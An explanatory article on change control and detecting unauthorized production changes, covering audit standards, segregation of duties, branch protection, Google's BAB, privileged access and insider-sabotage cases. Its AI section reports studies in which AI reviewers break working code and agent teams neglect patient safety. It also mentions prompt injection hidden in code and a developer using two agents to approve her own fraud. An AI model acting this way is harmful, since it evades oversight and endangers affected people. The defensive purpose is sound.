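# Developer access to production and the detection of unauthorized system changes

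## What is a change to production, and when is it unauthorized?

Production is the live computer environment that real users and transactions depend on. Deployment is putting new code, settings or model files into production. Change control is the set of rules and records an organization uses to decide what may run in production and to check afterwards that nothing else does. A change in production is unauthorized if the approved process did not authorize it in the form in which it runs.

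The end of that definition matters because an approval covers specific code, tested in a specific way and installed by specific people. A company can therefore have a signed approval and still have an unauthorized change, if the code on the server differs from the code someone approved.

### One line of code, from request to release

Suppose a bank's savings software rounds interest down to the whole cent, but the account's terms promise rounding to the nearest cent. A developer can fix this with one line of code. *IT Change Management*, a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, describes a sample ten-step change process, and a strict organisation would put even this fix through all ten steps.

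Someone in the savings department notices the fault and opens a ticket. This starts the change record, which will show who requested, approved and tested the change. The ticket then gains a detailed description, a test plan and a rollback plan, which explains how to restore the old version if the new one fails. The department sets out the change's costs, benefits and risks. A change advisory board of business and IT managers authorises the request, rejects it or asks for more information. Somebody then sets a date and names an implementer and a tester.

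The code meanwhile moves through several environments, which are separate copies of the system. The developer works in the development environment, where a mistake harms no customer. She takes the file out of the code repository, a store that keeps every version of the program, changes the line and puts the file back. The repository records which lines changed, when, and under whose name. In the test environment, testers run the new version on made-up accounts and check that interest of $1.237 now comes out as $1.24, not $1.23 as before. They avoid real customer data because having it in a test system is itself a significant risk, as the *FISCAM Security Management Questionnaire* notes. The questionnaire is part of the US Government Accountability Office's June 2026 manual for auditors of federal systems. Staff from the savings department then try the new version in a user acceptance environment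 and sign that it does what they asked for.

The line reaches production only at this point. The IIA wants someone independent of the development team to move it there, and in many organisations this is a change and release manager. The deployment tool logs the version, the time and the account that released it. Someone checks that interest is calculated correctly, compares the implemented change with the planned one, and closes the ticket.

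By this point, the records of a one-line code change include a ticket, a board decision, a repository history, a set of test results, a sign-off from users and a deployment log. Different people and programs produced these records, so anyone who wanted to hide a change in them would have to falsify several.

### What else counts as a change

A live system's behavior depends on more than its code. The IIA's guide applies change control to any alteration of the IT assets that business services depend on. An EU regulation for banks and other financial firms is about as broad. Its change procedures cover software, hardware, firmware, systems and security parameters. In practice, all of the following count as changes.

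- Database edits. An engineer who corrects a balance directly in a table changes production without touching a program, and so does one who restores yesterday's copy of the whole database.
- Settings, such as an interest rate, a firewall rule or a switch that turns a feature on.
- Permissions, meaning who may read, alter or run what.
- Scheduled jobs, for example a program that copies the day's transactions from one system to another each night.
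- Updates that a software vendor pushes out automatically. Nobody inside the organisation may have asked for them.
- In an AI system, the model weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model responds) and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's message). A new weights file or one added sentence in the prompt can alter every answer while the surrounding program stays as it was.

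Changes to permissions count as changes to production because they can affect how a system runs as well as who can use it. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), written by Cloudflare's chief executive, describes an example. Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. A change to one database's permissions caused the database to write multiple entries into a file used by the company's bot-management system. The file doubled in size and went out to every machine on the network. It now exceeded the size limit of the software that read it, so the software failed and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages, even though no one had attacked the network.

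### Four ways for a change to be unauthorized

The plainest case is a change that nobody approved. The bank's developer, tired of waiting for the board, logs in to the live server and edits the line herself without a ticket. But a missing ticket does not prove that a change was unauthorized, because a change can be approved without its own ticket. The IIA describes preapproved changes, which are frequent, low-risk, and cleared by the board as a class, and blanket changes, where one master ticket covers, say, a month of firewall-rule updates. A reviewer therefore has to check whether any approval covers the change. A loosely worded blanket ticket can cover nearly anything, and checking tickets will not expose this weakness in the process.

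A change can be approved and still depart from its approval. For example, the board clears the rounding repair, but the released version also alters overdraft fees. Production can also receive less than it should. In 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital set out to replace decade-old code with new code on eight servers, and the new code reused the flag that had once activated the old. According to findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, quoted in Varma's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a technician did not copy the new code to one of the servers, no second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a review. The reused flag activated the old code on that server. In 45 minutes the system sent more than four million orders into the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight eventually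 lost more than $460 million, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*. Nobody had added anything to that server, but it differed from what Knight had decided to run because the new code was missing.

An approved change is still unauthorized if the wrong person deploys it. Suppose the board has approved the rounding repair and the testers have passed it, but the developer deploys it herself with an administrator's password, even though the process reserves deployment for the release manager. The code on the server may match the approved code exactly, but the process authorized a release only through an independent person. Without that person, only the developer can vouch that she deployed what the board saw. The EU regulation requires a similar separation between the people who approve changes and the people who request or implement them. Detecting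 this kind of change takes a record of who deployed it, because comparing files can't show that.

If the savings system stops at two in the morning, the fix can't wait for a board to meet. GAO accepts that formal authorization and testing may not be feasible before an emergency change, but expects the change to go through the same review, testing and approval as a scheduled one shortly afterwards. The EU regulation likewise requires firms to document, reassess and approve emergency changes after making them. An emergency change is therefore only provisionally authorized, and it becomes unauthorized if the approval never comes. Neither text gives a number of days, so an organization has to set its own deadline to be able to tell when approval is overdue.

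This case arises easily because the pressure disappears once the service is back. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs (2025) listed questions for organisations that had improvised workarounds, including who had approved their emergency routing changes, and whether anyone planned to undo the workarounds or they were now permanent. According to GAO, emergency repairs often involve tools that grant far broader access than the job would normally need, so the changes that skip review at first are often the ones made with the most access.

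None of these four cases depends on intent. GAO attributes unauthorized changes to both errors and malicious activity. The Knight technician missed a server by mistake, but skipping it deliberately would have left the same files in the same place. If the definition depended on motive, nobody could count unauthorized changes without first investigating each one.

Harm does not determine whether a change is unauthorized either, since an approved change can also bring a system down. An unapproved change is still unauthorized even if it fixes a fault that everybody else had ignored. The IIA suggests that managers track the number of unauthorized changes and, separately, the share of changes that caused no outage or other trouble.

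### Why a test in March says little about September

Companies use software to produce their financial accounts, so auditors have to test the software too. Suppose an auditor recalculates the interest on a batch of bank accounts in March and finds that the bank's system got every one right. If the bank is still running the same program in September, the March result is strong evidence that the system still calculates interest correctly, because an unchanged program does the calculation the same way each time.

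PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for audits of internal control, applies this idea in a method called benchmarking. An auditor who has tested an automated control may conclude in a later year that it still works, without repeating the test, on two conditions. First, the controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must be effective, and the auditor must keep testing them. Second, the auditor must verify that the automated control has not changed since the last test. The same logic applies within a single year, so if either condition is not met, the March test shows only that the control worked in March.

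An unchanged program is not quite enough to show that a control still works. The standard gives the example of a program that calculates interest income from a table of rates, which someone can edit without changing the program. It also describes a control whose designer assumed that a file would hold only positive amounts. The control stops working once negative amounts arrive, even though nobody has altered it.

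The standard mentions a report of compilation dates as possible evidence that a program is unchanged. Compilation turns the code a programmer writes into the form a machine runs. If the auditor tested a program in March and the report shows a compilation date in June, that is a sign that somebody has replaced it. The auditor also has to judge whether the report is reliable. After a period that depends on the circumstances, the standard calls for a fresh test to set a new starting point.

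IT general controls are the controls over an organization's IT processes, such as granting access and managing changes, that keep its systems and the automated checks inside them working properly. AUASB's *ASA 315 and the Auditor's Responsibilities for General IT Controls* (2022), a bulletin from Australia's auditing standards board, gives an example of how a gap in these controls can undermine an audit. A company's accounting software posts a transaction only if the purchase order, shipping document and invoice agree. The auditor tests this check and the control that prevents tampering with it, and finds that both work. But nothing prevents unauthorized access to the database that holds the usernames and passwords of people allowed to alter the check. Anyone who got into that database could have become an authorized user, so the auditor may be unable to rely on either test. The bulletin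 says that auditors who rely on IT general controls should test them every year, because so much else depends on them.

### Preventing a change and finding one

AS 2201 distinguishes preventive controls, meant to stop an error or fraud from occurring, from detective controls, meant to find one that has already occurred. For changes to production, the preventive controls are required approvals, limits on who can access production, and separate roles for writing and releasing code. The detective controls are monitoring production for changes, matching each change to an approval, and reporting any that have no match.

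Detection is necessary even when access is strictly limited, mainly because somebody always has access. AUASB points out that limiting who can enter a database does not stop the people with access from altering the data. PCAOB adds that people can defeat controls by colluding, and that managers can override them. A list of permissions also shows only who had access when it was made, so a list from December will not include an engineer who had access for one night in June.

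A permission list shows what people were able to do, but the auditor needs to know what they did. Where a control against unauthorized changes has failed, AUASB therefore suggests that the auditor may check the change log for any such changes. The result depends on the log's reliability, so The IIA has auditors check that nobody can manipulate or destroy the records of changes.

Detective controls also have limits, because they help only if someone reads the alerts in time to act. According to Finextra, nearly 100 automated e-mails pointed to the fault in Knight's system before the bad trades began, but the firm did not act on them. Once trading opened, the damage took only 45 minutes.

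It also needs a quick way to tell whether a file still matches the version somebody approved. The usual tool is a hash, a short value that a program computes from the file's contents. A toy version could add up the digits. If a file contains the rate 5.25, the sum is 5 + 2 + 5 = 12. Raising the rate to 5.35 changes the sum to 13, which reveals the edit. But changing the rate from 5.25 to 2.55 leaves the sum at 12, so this simple hash would not detect the edit.

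Real hash functions mix in every character and its position, so in practice any change, however small, gives a completely different value. With the common function SHA-256, "hello" produces a 64-character value that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" produces one that begins 185f8db3. An enormous file of model weights also produces a 64-character value. Two different files can in principle share a value, but a good function makes such a pair impractical to find.

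The bank can therefore store the hash of its savings program on the day of approval and compute it again in September. If the values match, the program file is the same. If they differ, the file has changed, but the hash doesn't show which line changed, who changed it or whether anyone approved it.

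## Why are people who write code kept from releasing it, and what replaces that rule when teams do both?

Comparing hashes finds a wrong file only after it has reached production. An older safeguard works earlier, by preventing the person who writes code from also installing it. Accountants call the general principle segregation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one person can both carry out an improper act and conceal it. For example, the clerk who enters a supplier's invoice does not sign the cheque.

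Suppose the bank developer who fixed the rounding fault decides to send the leftover fractions of a cent to her own account. If she can write the code, install it and edit the deployment log, she can do it alone and erase the evidence afterwards. If other people install the code and keep the log, she has to get the code past the installer and can't hide the attempt. Dividing the work this way also catches honest mistakes, because a second person handles the code before customers depend on it.

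### The rule in the federal audit manual

The traditional rule, set out in control SD.01.01.02 of GAO's audit manual, is that programmers should not be able to move code into production or access production software or data. The control lists nineteen IT duties that an agency may need to separate, including programming, testing, authorizing changes, moving code and monitoring logs.

The manual also says that a person who administers access controls should not administer changes to applications or databases, since she could grant herself access, make a change and then remove the access. System administrators should not maintain the log software or review its reports. GAO expects access controls, not just a written policy, to enforce these separations, and has auditors question staff, read the documents and watch people at work.

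A four-person IT office can't assign nineteen duties to nineteen different people, so control SD.01.03.01 lets organizations with limited resources use alternatives, such as having a supervisor review the work or someone monitor the audit records afterwards. The auditor checks that the paperwork for each exception is recent, approved by the right person, and accurate about the effect on the systems, and looks at the progress of the promised alternatives. The auditor then tests whether those alternatives work and whether management knowingly accepted the remaining risk.

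Log review can only detect an unauthorized change after it happens, so it is a weaker safeguard than having someone other than the developer release the code. It also fails if the reviewer doesn't understand the log entries.

### The objection from teams that run what they build

Many software teams now write a service, release it themselves and fix it when it breaks, even at night. This is often called DevOps, a blend of "development" and "operations". These teams object that the traditional rule gives the release to someone who knows less about the change. The engineer who wrote it knows what to watch in the minutes after it goes live, while a release manager may be able to check only that the ticket was signed. Waiting for that signature also encourages teams to release changes in large batches, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a failure.

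British evidence gives the objection some support. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, analysed more than a million production changes and found that failed technology changes accounted for a quarter of the high-severity incidents that harm consumers and markets, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *Implementing technology change successes and pitfalls in financial services* (2021). Change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes it reviewed for 2019, and at some firms the board had never rejected one, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). The regulator suggested that the boards may act more as "flight control" than as a check on quality, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021).

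A board with a high approval rate may still be useful, because teams may repair or withdraw weak changes before the meeting if they know the board will ask about them. But a board that has never refused a change has trouble showing that it would refuse a weak one.

The usual answer to the objection is to keep the rule's purpose without requiring a separate department. DORA, a research group at Google Cloud that studies how organizations deliver software, agrees that no individual should control a change from end to end. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends preventing this through peer review, in which a colleague reads and approves each change during development. On this view, every change needs the support of two people who understand it, whichever department they work in.

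A teammate is more likely than a release manager to notice that a rounding fix also affects overdraft fees, but she is also more likely to share the author's deadline and manager, and to be friends with the author. Peer review therefore gives up some independence for a better understanding of the change, which suits organizations that worry more about mistakes than about dishonest staff.

### What the survey evidence shows

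This advice is based on DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, a survey with almost 1,000 respondents. DORA asked about two kinds of approval process. In the heavyweight kind, a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board, must approve significant changes. In the lightweight kind, team members clearly understand how a change gets from "submitted" to "accepted". DORA then compared the answers with measures of performance, including how often teams deploy and what share of their changes degrade the service and need a repair.

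Respondents whose organizations had the heavyweight process were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. Those with a clear process were 1.8 times as likely to be elite performers, DORA's top group. The researchers found no evidence that boards lower the rate of failed changes. Their data did support the idea that more approvals lead to slower, larger releases, which fail more often.

The survey has several limits. It covers a single point in time, so it can't separate cause from effect. DORA observes that organizations often add approvals after a run of bad releases, so poor performance could be a cause of heavy approval as well as a result. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and referrals from other respondents (snowball sampling), and accepts that they probably came from organizations already familiar with DevOps. They also reported on their own employers.

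The survey's failure rate can miss unauthorized changes because it counts only changes that degrade a service. A developer could quietly divert fractions of a cent without degrading anything. The survey is fair evidence that outside boards do little for reliability, but it doesn't test whether a teammate's review stops a dishonest insider as well as a separate release team would.

### Enforcing peer review, and switching it off

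Peer review replaces the old rule only if nobody can skip it. Code-hosting services such as GitHub enforce review with branch-protection rules. A team builds its releases from one version of the code, called the main branch. A developer edits a separate copy and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her edits into the main branch. The branch-protection rule makes the service refuse the merge until certain conditions are met, typically that the tests pass and that someone other than the author has approved the change.

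How well the rule works depends on how it is configured. Suppose a colleague approves the rounding repair, and the developer then adds a line and merges. Unless the rule cancels an approval whenever the code changes, the extra line enters the main branch unread under the earlier approval. A reviewer can create a similar gap by adding his own edit to the proposal and then approving the whole thing. One person with two accounts can also get around the rule by submitting code from one and approving it from the other.

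The biggest weakness of a review rule is that somebody can edit it. A developer with administrator rights over the repository can turn protection off at 14:02, merge her change at 14:03 and turn protection back on at 14:04. An auditor who looks at the settings in December will find the rule switched on. For business workflows such as payments, GAO has the auditor consider whether the workflow is itself under configuration control, so that authorized users can't bypass the separation of duties built into it. The same reasoning applies to review rules. An organization can let only people who don't write the code edit the rules, or store the rules in a file that nobody can change without a review. In either case, it can send an alert to a third party whenever the rules change.

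An auditor who wants to rely on enforced peer review would inspect:

- The current settings of the rule, and the log of every edit to them during the audit period.
- The names of everyone who can edit the rule or is exempt from it.
- For a selection of merged changes, who wrote and approved each one, and whether the approval came after the last edit. DORA recommends keeping a record of authors and authenticated approvals for every change, which makes this test quick.
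- The deployment settings, to see whether production accepts code from anywhere besides the protected branch.
- Any approved exceptions, with evidence that the alternative safeguards operated.
- What happens when a developer tries to merge an unapproved change while the auditor watches, preferably in a test repository with identical settings.

A protected branch does not stop someone who can log in to the live server from editing the files there. That access depends on who has an administrator account.

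### How Google checks code at the moment of release

The deployment settings in that list point to a further gap, because several steps separate the code reviewed in the repository from the program users depend on in production. Google links the two with a system called Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), which it described in a document last updated in May 2024. Borg is the software that assigns programs to machines in Google's data centres.

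An engineer's change starts with code review. Google keeps most of its source code in one repository, where at least one engineer other than the author must approve a change, and the owners of the affected system must agree to it. A build system then turns the source code into a program. It runs in an isolated environment, away from the employees who request builds, and produces provenance, a signed certificate listing the sources and settings that went into the program along with the program's hash. If somebody alters the program afterwards, the signature no longer matches. (Tampering during the build is a separate danger.)

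The program next goes into a container image, which packages it with what it needs to run. In production, the program runs under a service identity, an account that belongs to the service rather than a person. The program uses this identity to prove to other services that it may read their data. Only the employees responsible for running the service can deploy software under its identity.

BAB does its main work when one of those employees asks Borg to start the program. Borg's central controller consults BAB before it issues the credentials that the program needs, and BAB compares the program with a policy for that service. By default the policy has three requirements:

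1. Google can trace the program back to human-readable source code.
2. That source code comes from the approved place in the repository, which generally means that someone reviewed it.
3. The settings supplied at deployment went through the same review as the code.

If the program fails the check, Borg doesn't start it, even though the employee has permission to deploy. An engineer at Google can therefore both write and release a change, which the traditional rule forbids. But BAB normally stops her from using an identity that can read user data to run code that nobody else has approved.

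After deployment, a BAB process checks at least once a day for running programs that don't meet the latest version of their policy, perhaps because the policy has become stricter since they started. It alerts the service's owners, who have to deal with the problem, so a program that fails this check can keep running for a time. Editing a policy counts as a code change and needs its own review, whereas someone with permission to edit a branch-protection rule can change it without one.

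In an emergency, an engineer can override the deployment check with a special flag, but must give a justification. BAB logs the justification with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the team that owns the service and Google's central security team. The check then no longer prevents an unauthorized change, but the change can still be detected. Because the security team is notified too, the engineer's colleagues can't agree among themselves to overlook the override.

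BAB doesn't cover everything equally. Services without access to sensitive data may have a looser policy or none, and a few others have approved exceptions. Google often lacks the same review controls over changes that outside developers make to the open-source code it uses. It also says that human review before deployment doesn't suit the iterative development of machine-learning code, where it relies on alternative controls that it doesn't describe. A researcher may run many slightly different experiments in a day, so reviewing each one first would be difficult. But at a company whose main product is an AI model, an exception for machine-learning code could cover much of the most important work. Outsiders can judge BAB's design but not how well it has worked, because Google gives no figures for how often it blocks a release or how often engineers override it.

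### What is a second reviewer worth when AI writes the code?

Peer review assumes that someone other than the author checks each change. AI coding agents, which can write and submit code on a user's behalf, put that in doubt because they now review code too. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests by AI agents in public repositories between January 2024 and April 2026. At least one AI reviewer had commented on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%, and in most of those cases the author and reviewer were the same product. Such reviews were almost unknown in early 2025 but numbered tens of thousands a quarter by that summer. The data don't show whether a person also reviewed the code.

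How much an AI reviewer helps depends heavily on which model writes the code and which reviews it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5, both of which now have successors. One model wrote a solution, then a reviewer, which could read the code but not run it, submitted a final version. Hidden tests checked whether that version was correct.

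| Writer | Correct without review | After review by Claude | After review by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed Codex's solutions, it repaired 26 that had failed and broke 5 that had worked. Codex repaired 3 of Claude's and broke 13. When Claude reviewed its own work, it repaired 3 and broke 3. Xiang and colleagues suggest that review helps when the reviewer is stronger than the writer. Their reviewers always had to submit a program, which encouraged needless rewriting, and a reviewer who could only approve or object would do less damage. Even so, an organization can't assume that adding an AI reviewer will improve its code.

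A second reader helps most when the two readers make different mistakes. Suppose one change in ten contains a fault and a reviewer overlooks one fault in ten. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the author's, one faulty change gets through review for every hundred changes written. If the reviewer misreads the problem exactly as the author did, all ten faulty changes in that hundred get through.

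*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) measured how often AI-written programs fail on the same inputs. The researchers repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 human programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program, this time with AI agents using 23 models and three programming languages. They ran each of the 48 programs that passed an entry test on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

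The human programmers of 1986 also failed together more often than chance would predict, so shared blind spots aren't peculiar to AI. Even so, when Ron and colleagues let three programs vote on each answer, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. Voting is a different task from review, but the result suggests that a second AI adds something, though less than it would if the two AIs' errors were independent.

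One proposed remedy is to have the reviewer check the code against an external standard that gives a definite answer. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI review is unreliable without one. That would help with many faults, but the shared failures in the missile-defence program started in the specification. If the bank's account terms require rounding to the nearest cent but don't cover an exact half cent, the agent that writes the code and the agent that reviews it may well make the same guess. A person in the savings department would have to decide how to round the half cent.

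Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judge their own code more leniently when they review it in the conversation where they wrote it than in a new one. A general preference for their own work seems to be less of a problem, since *Style, Not Self* (2026) reports only one clear case, which disappeared during the controlled study. Starting the reviewer in a new conversation is an easy precaution.

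In larger teams, each agent may also leave responsibility for the overall result to the others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked teams of nine agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose. With a model called Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for those written by a single agent.

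The researchers then required a reviewer to approve every piece of work. They tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and a manager who reviewed everything, each with and without instructions to look for safety problems. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Teams without a lead had tested the assembled program less often and had been less likely to fix the harm they noticed. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing explained 84% of the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task, but less in a second task, which involved a program that recommends news articles.

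Srinivasan and colleagues used only cooperative Claude models and measured how the agents weighed safety against cost, not whether reviewers caught unauthorized changes. Their result still exposes a weakness in any process that collects approvals piece by piece. Every part of a release can be approved without anyone checking what the parts do together.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, and recommends requiring several independent agents to agree before a change goes ahead. It also concedes that a model may miss the kinds of flaws it tends to write, and that an attacker can hide instructions in code to manipulate the agent reading it, which is known as prompt injection. Human reviewers do seem to pay attention to AI-written code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 developers and found that they looked longer at code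 labeled as AI-written, even when they said they treated all code alike. This does not show that they found more faults.

These experiments concern mistakes, but segregation of duties also exists to stop one person from acting alone. Suppose the bank's developer tells one agent to write the code that diverts fractions of a cent, and a second agent, whose instructions she also controls, to approve it. The repository shows an author and a reviewer, but only one person made the decisions. The problem is largely the same if she approves the first agent's code herself. If a bank wants agents to write its code without losing the protection of the old rule, at least one approval must come from someone who neither gave the writing agent its task nor controls the reviewing agent. Neither agent should hold credentials that let it edit the review rule.

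## Who can still change production directly?

The bank's developers can no longer release code on their own, and a protected branch enforces the review. But somebody still has to patch the savings system's servers, repair its database and restore its backups. These jobs need privileged accounts, which let their holders alter systems, permissions or logs without that review.

### Routes around the release process

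| Who has the access | What they can change without a release |
|---|---|
| Operating-system administrators | Program files, scheduled jobs and the server's own logs |
| Database administrators | Balances, interest rates and any other value in a table |
| Cloud administrators, through the provider's web console | Whole servers, firewall rules, backups, and how long the system keeps its logs |
| Deployment-tool administrators | Where the tool takes code from, and which checks it runs first |
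| Service accounts, which programs use to log in to other programs | Whatever the program may change |
| Vendors who log in to support their product | The product, and often the server under it |

Service accounts are the easiest route to overlook. The bank's nightly job that copies transactions has to log in to the database, so its password sits in a settings file. An engineer who can read that file can log in as the job, even though she isn't listed as a database administrator. Similarly, the bank may see a single support account for its database supplier and not know how many of the supplier's staff use it.

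An inventory therefore works better if it starts with systems rather than staff. For each server, database and tool, the bank lists every account that can write to it and every person who can use that account, including anyone who can read or reset its password. GAO likewise looks for a complete list of the individuals who may use privileged accounts, which is harder to produce than a list of the accounts.

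Organizations often choose their access controls from SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Control AC-2 covers accounts from approval to removal. AC-6 sets out least privilege, the principle that people and programs get only the access their tasks require. CM-5 requires an organization to define and enforce limits on who can change a system. An addition, CM-5(5), applies those limits to production and calls for regular reviews of who holds the privileges.

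FedRAMP, the US program that vets cloud services for federal use, publishes the current wording in *Access Control (AC)* and *Configuration Management (CM)*. Much of it consists of blanks for each organization to fill in. For instance, AC-2 requires an organization to review its accounts but lets it choose how often, and FedRAMP sets no interval of its own. An auditor who hears that a bank complies with AC-2 still has to ask what the bank wrote in the blanks.

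### Why a shared account hides who acted

Suppose three database administrators know the password of an account called dbadmin. At 2:13 one morning, someone uses it to raise the interest rate on a single customer's savings. The log correctly records that the change was made from dbadmin, but not who was using the account. The work schedule shows who was on duty, but any of the three could have logged in from home. So could an administrator who left last year, if nobody has changed the password since.

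AC-2 addresses the last problem by requiring a process for changing shared passwords when someone leaves the group. An addition, AC-2(9), permits shared accounts only under conditions that the organization sets. *AC-2(9): Account Management* reproduces commentary in which NIST advises caution because of the lack of accountability. A shared account weakens deterrence as well as detection, because people have less reason to fear a log that they know can't identify them.

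### Named accounts and password vaults

The simplest remedy is to give each administrator a separate account. Actions can then be traced to an account, but not always to a person, because someone can steal a colleague's password or use a colleague's unlocked computer. According to the Justice Department, after a bank fired a cloud engineer named Brody, he opened sessions in other employees' names, deleted the bank's code repositories and ran a script to delete logs. Requiring a second proof of identity at login, such as a physical security key, makes such impersonation harder.

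Some systems have a built-in account, such as root on a Linux server, that the bank can't split into a named account for each administrator. The bank controls access to such accounts with a password vault. An administrator signs in to the vault under her own name, enters a ticket number and checks out the root password. When she returns it, or after an hour, the vault changes the password on the server, so her copy stops working. The server's log still identifies the user only as root, but the bank can check the vault's log to see who had the password at the time.

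This fails if the vault lets two people hold the password at once, or if the administrator uses her hour to create another account or install her own login key, since she can then return the password and still get back in. The bank therefore needs an alert for any new account or key on the server, and for any root login without a matching check-out. It also needs a way in when the vault is down. NIST describes "accounts of last resort" for such occasions and exempts them from automatic expiry, so even a bank with a good vault will have a few standing passwords, perhaps in a sealed envelope in a safe.

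### Time limits, recordings and a second person

If twenty administrators each need root for two hours a week but have it permanently, they, or a thief with a stolen password, could misuse it during 175,200 account-hours a year. Access that expires after each job cuts the total to 2,080 hours, about 1% of that. AC-2(2) requires temporary and emergency accounts to be removed or disabled automatically after a set period, which NIST prefers to letting administrators do it at their convenience. NIST also notes that emergency accounts may bypass the normal authorization, so somebody should check afterwards who opened them and why.

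Session recording captures the commands an administrator types, or a video of her screen. Ordinary logs may show that she was connected to the database for forty minutes but not what she did there. However, if she runs a script called "cleanup", the recording shows the script's name and perhaps its output, but not the line that changes an interest rate. Recordings also capture customer data, so they need protection too. Twenty administrators each recorded for two hours a week produce 40 hours of video, which nobody will watch in full, so recordings are more useful for investigating a known problem than for discovering one.

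Two-person approval can stop a change before it happens. CM-5(4) requires two people for changes to components the organization selects, and AC-3(2) requires two for commands it selects. NIST wants both people to be skilled enough to judge whether the change correctly carries out the approved one, and suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion, according to commentary reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*. A bank might require a second person for deleting a database, turning off a log or granting administrator rights. Requiring one for every routine command would be slow, and a colleague who receives thirty requests a day may stop reading them. FedRAMP includes neither control in its baselines, the sets of controls it expects of cloud services, so a service can meet a baseline without requiring a second person for any command.

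### When access ends too late, or the code stays behind

Time limits and vaults also have to stop employees who have just been fired. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) alleges that a company that hosted data for federal agencies fired two employees, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, on February 18, 2025. According to the indictment, the company disabled Sohaib's account at about 4:50 p.m., and his attempt to log in five minutes later failed, but Muneeb's access still worked. At about 4:56, Muneeb allegedly began locking other users out of a government database and deleting it, and by 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases. AC-2 requires organizations to notify account managers when someone leaves, but it lets each organization set the deadline.

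Disabling an account on time doesn't remove what its owner has installed. Davis Lu was a software developer at Eaton, a power-management company. Prosecutors didn't name the company, but The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) does. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, Lu began sabotaging the company's systems after a 2018 reorganization reduced his responsibilities and access. Some of his code kept starting new tasks on a server without ending the old ones, until the server crashed. He also deleted colleagues' profile files.

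Lu's kill switch would lock everyone out if his own account in Active Directory, the company's directory of users, stopped being active. The code was named IsDLEnabledinAD, short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, the company disabled his credentials on September 9, 2019, which triggered the switch and affected thousands of users around the world. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August.

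The company found the sabotage because it did visible damage. Production servers crashed on August 4, 2019, and the investigation turned up unauthorized code on a server, according to the Justice Department's *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company*. The kill switch still worked five weeks after the crash.

Prosecutors had to prove who caused the damage, so they didn't identify the missing control in their accounts. It was most likely the restriction in CM-5. Lu seems to have been able to put code on a production server without a second person examining it. A reviewer could have approved the code, but would probably have questioned a function named after its author. Regularly comparing the server with the approved code might also have exposed the kill switch while it was dormant.

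### What a year-end user list misses

A December list of administrators misses an engineer who had access for one night in June, and quarterly lists can miss her too. To find her, the auditor needs a log that records every creation, change and removal of privileged access during the year. AC-2(4) requires these events to be recorded automatically for accounts. GAO has auditors inspect the system's own list of privileged accounts and a selection of those created, enabled or modified during the period. The log must also cover changes to group membership, because adding an existing account to the administrators' group grants privileged access without creating a new account.

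An auditor can use arithmetic to check the log against the lists. If the bank had 12 administrators on January 1, and the log shows 9 grants and 7 removals, it should have 14 on December 31. If the list shows 15, either somebody gained access without a log entry or a recorded removal never took effect. But the check can't find an engineer whose grant and removal are both missing from the log, because the two omissions cancel out. For example, the totals would still agree if a security administrator gave herself access for one night and then erased both entries. The auditor can look for such cases by comparing the log of grants with the logins on the production servers. Every login should belong to someone recorded as having access at the time.

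Most organizations also hold periodic access reviews, in which someone confirms that each user still needs access. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Independent Performance Audit* (2025) found that a privileged user on one system had reviewed their own access. For this audit, which covered October 2024 to May 2025, the audit firm KPMG tested ten information systems for the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing. KPMG also found a new privileged user whose access began before anyone had documented the authorization.

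KPMG recommended a second, independent review of access for the people who carry out the reviews. The person who knows a system well enough to review its users is often one of its administrators, and so may end up reviewing their own access. KPMG still rated the agency's security program as effective overall, so this can happen in a reasonably well-run organization. Fixing it takes little work, since someone else needs to check only the reviewer's own entry.

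### Who keeps the administrators' logs?

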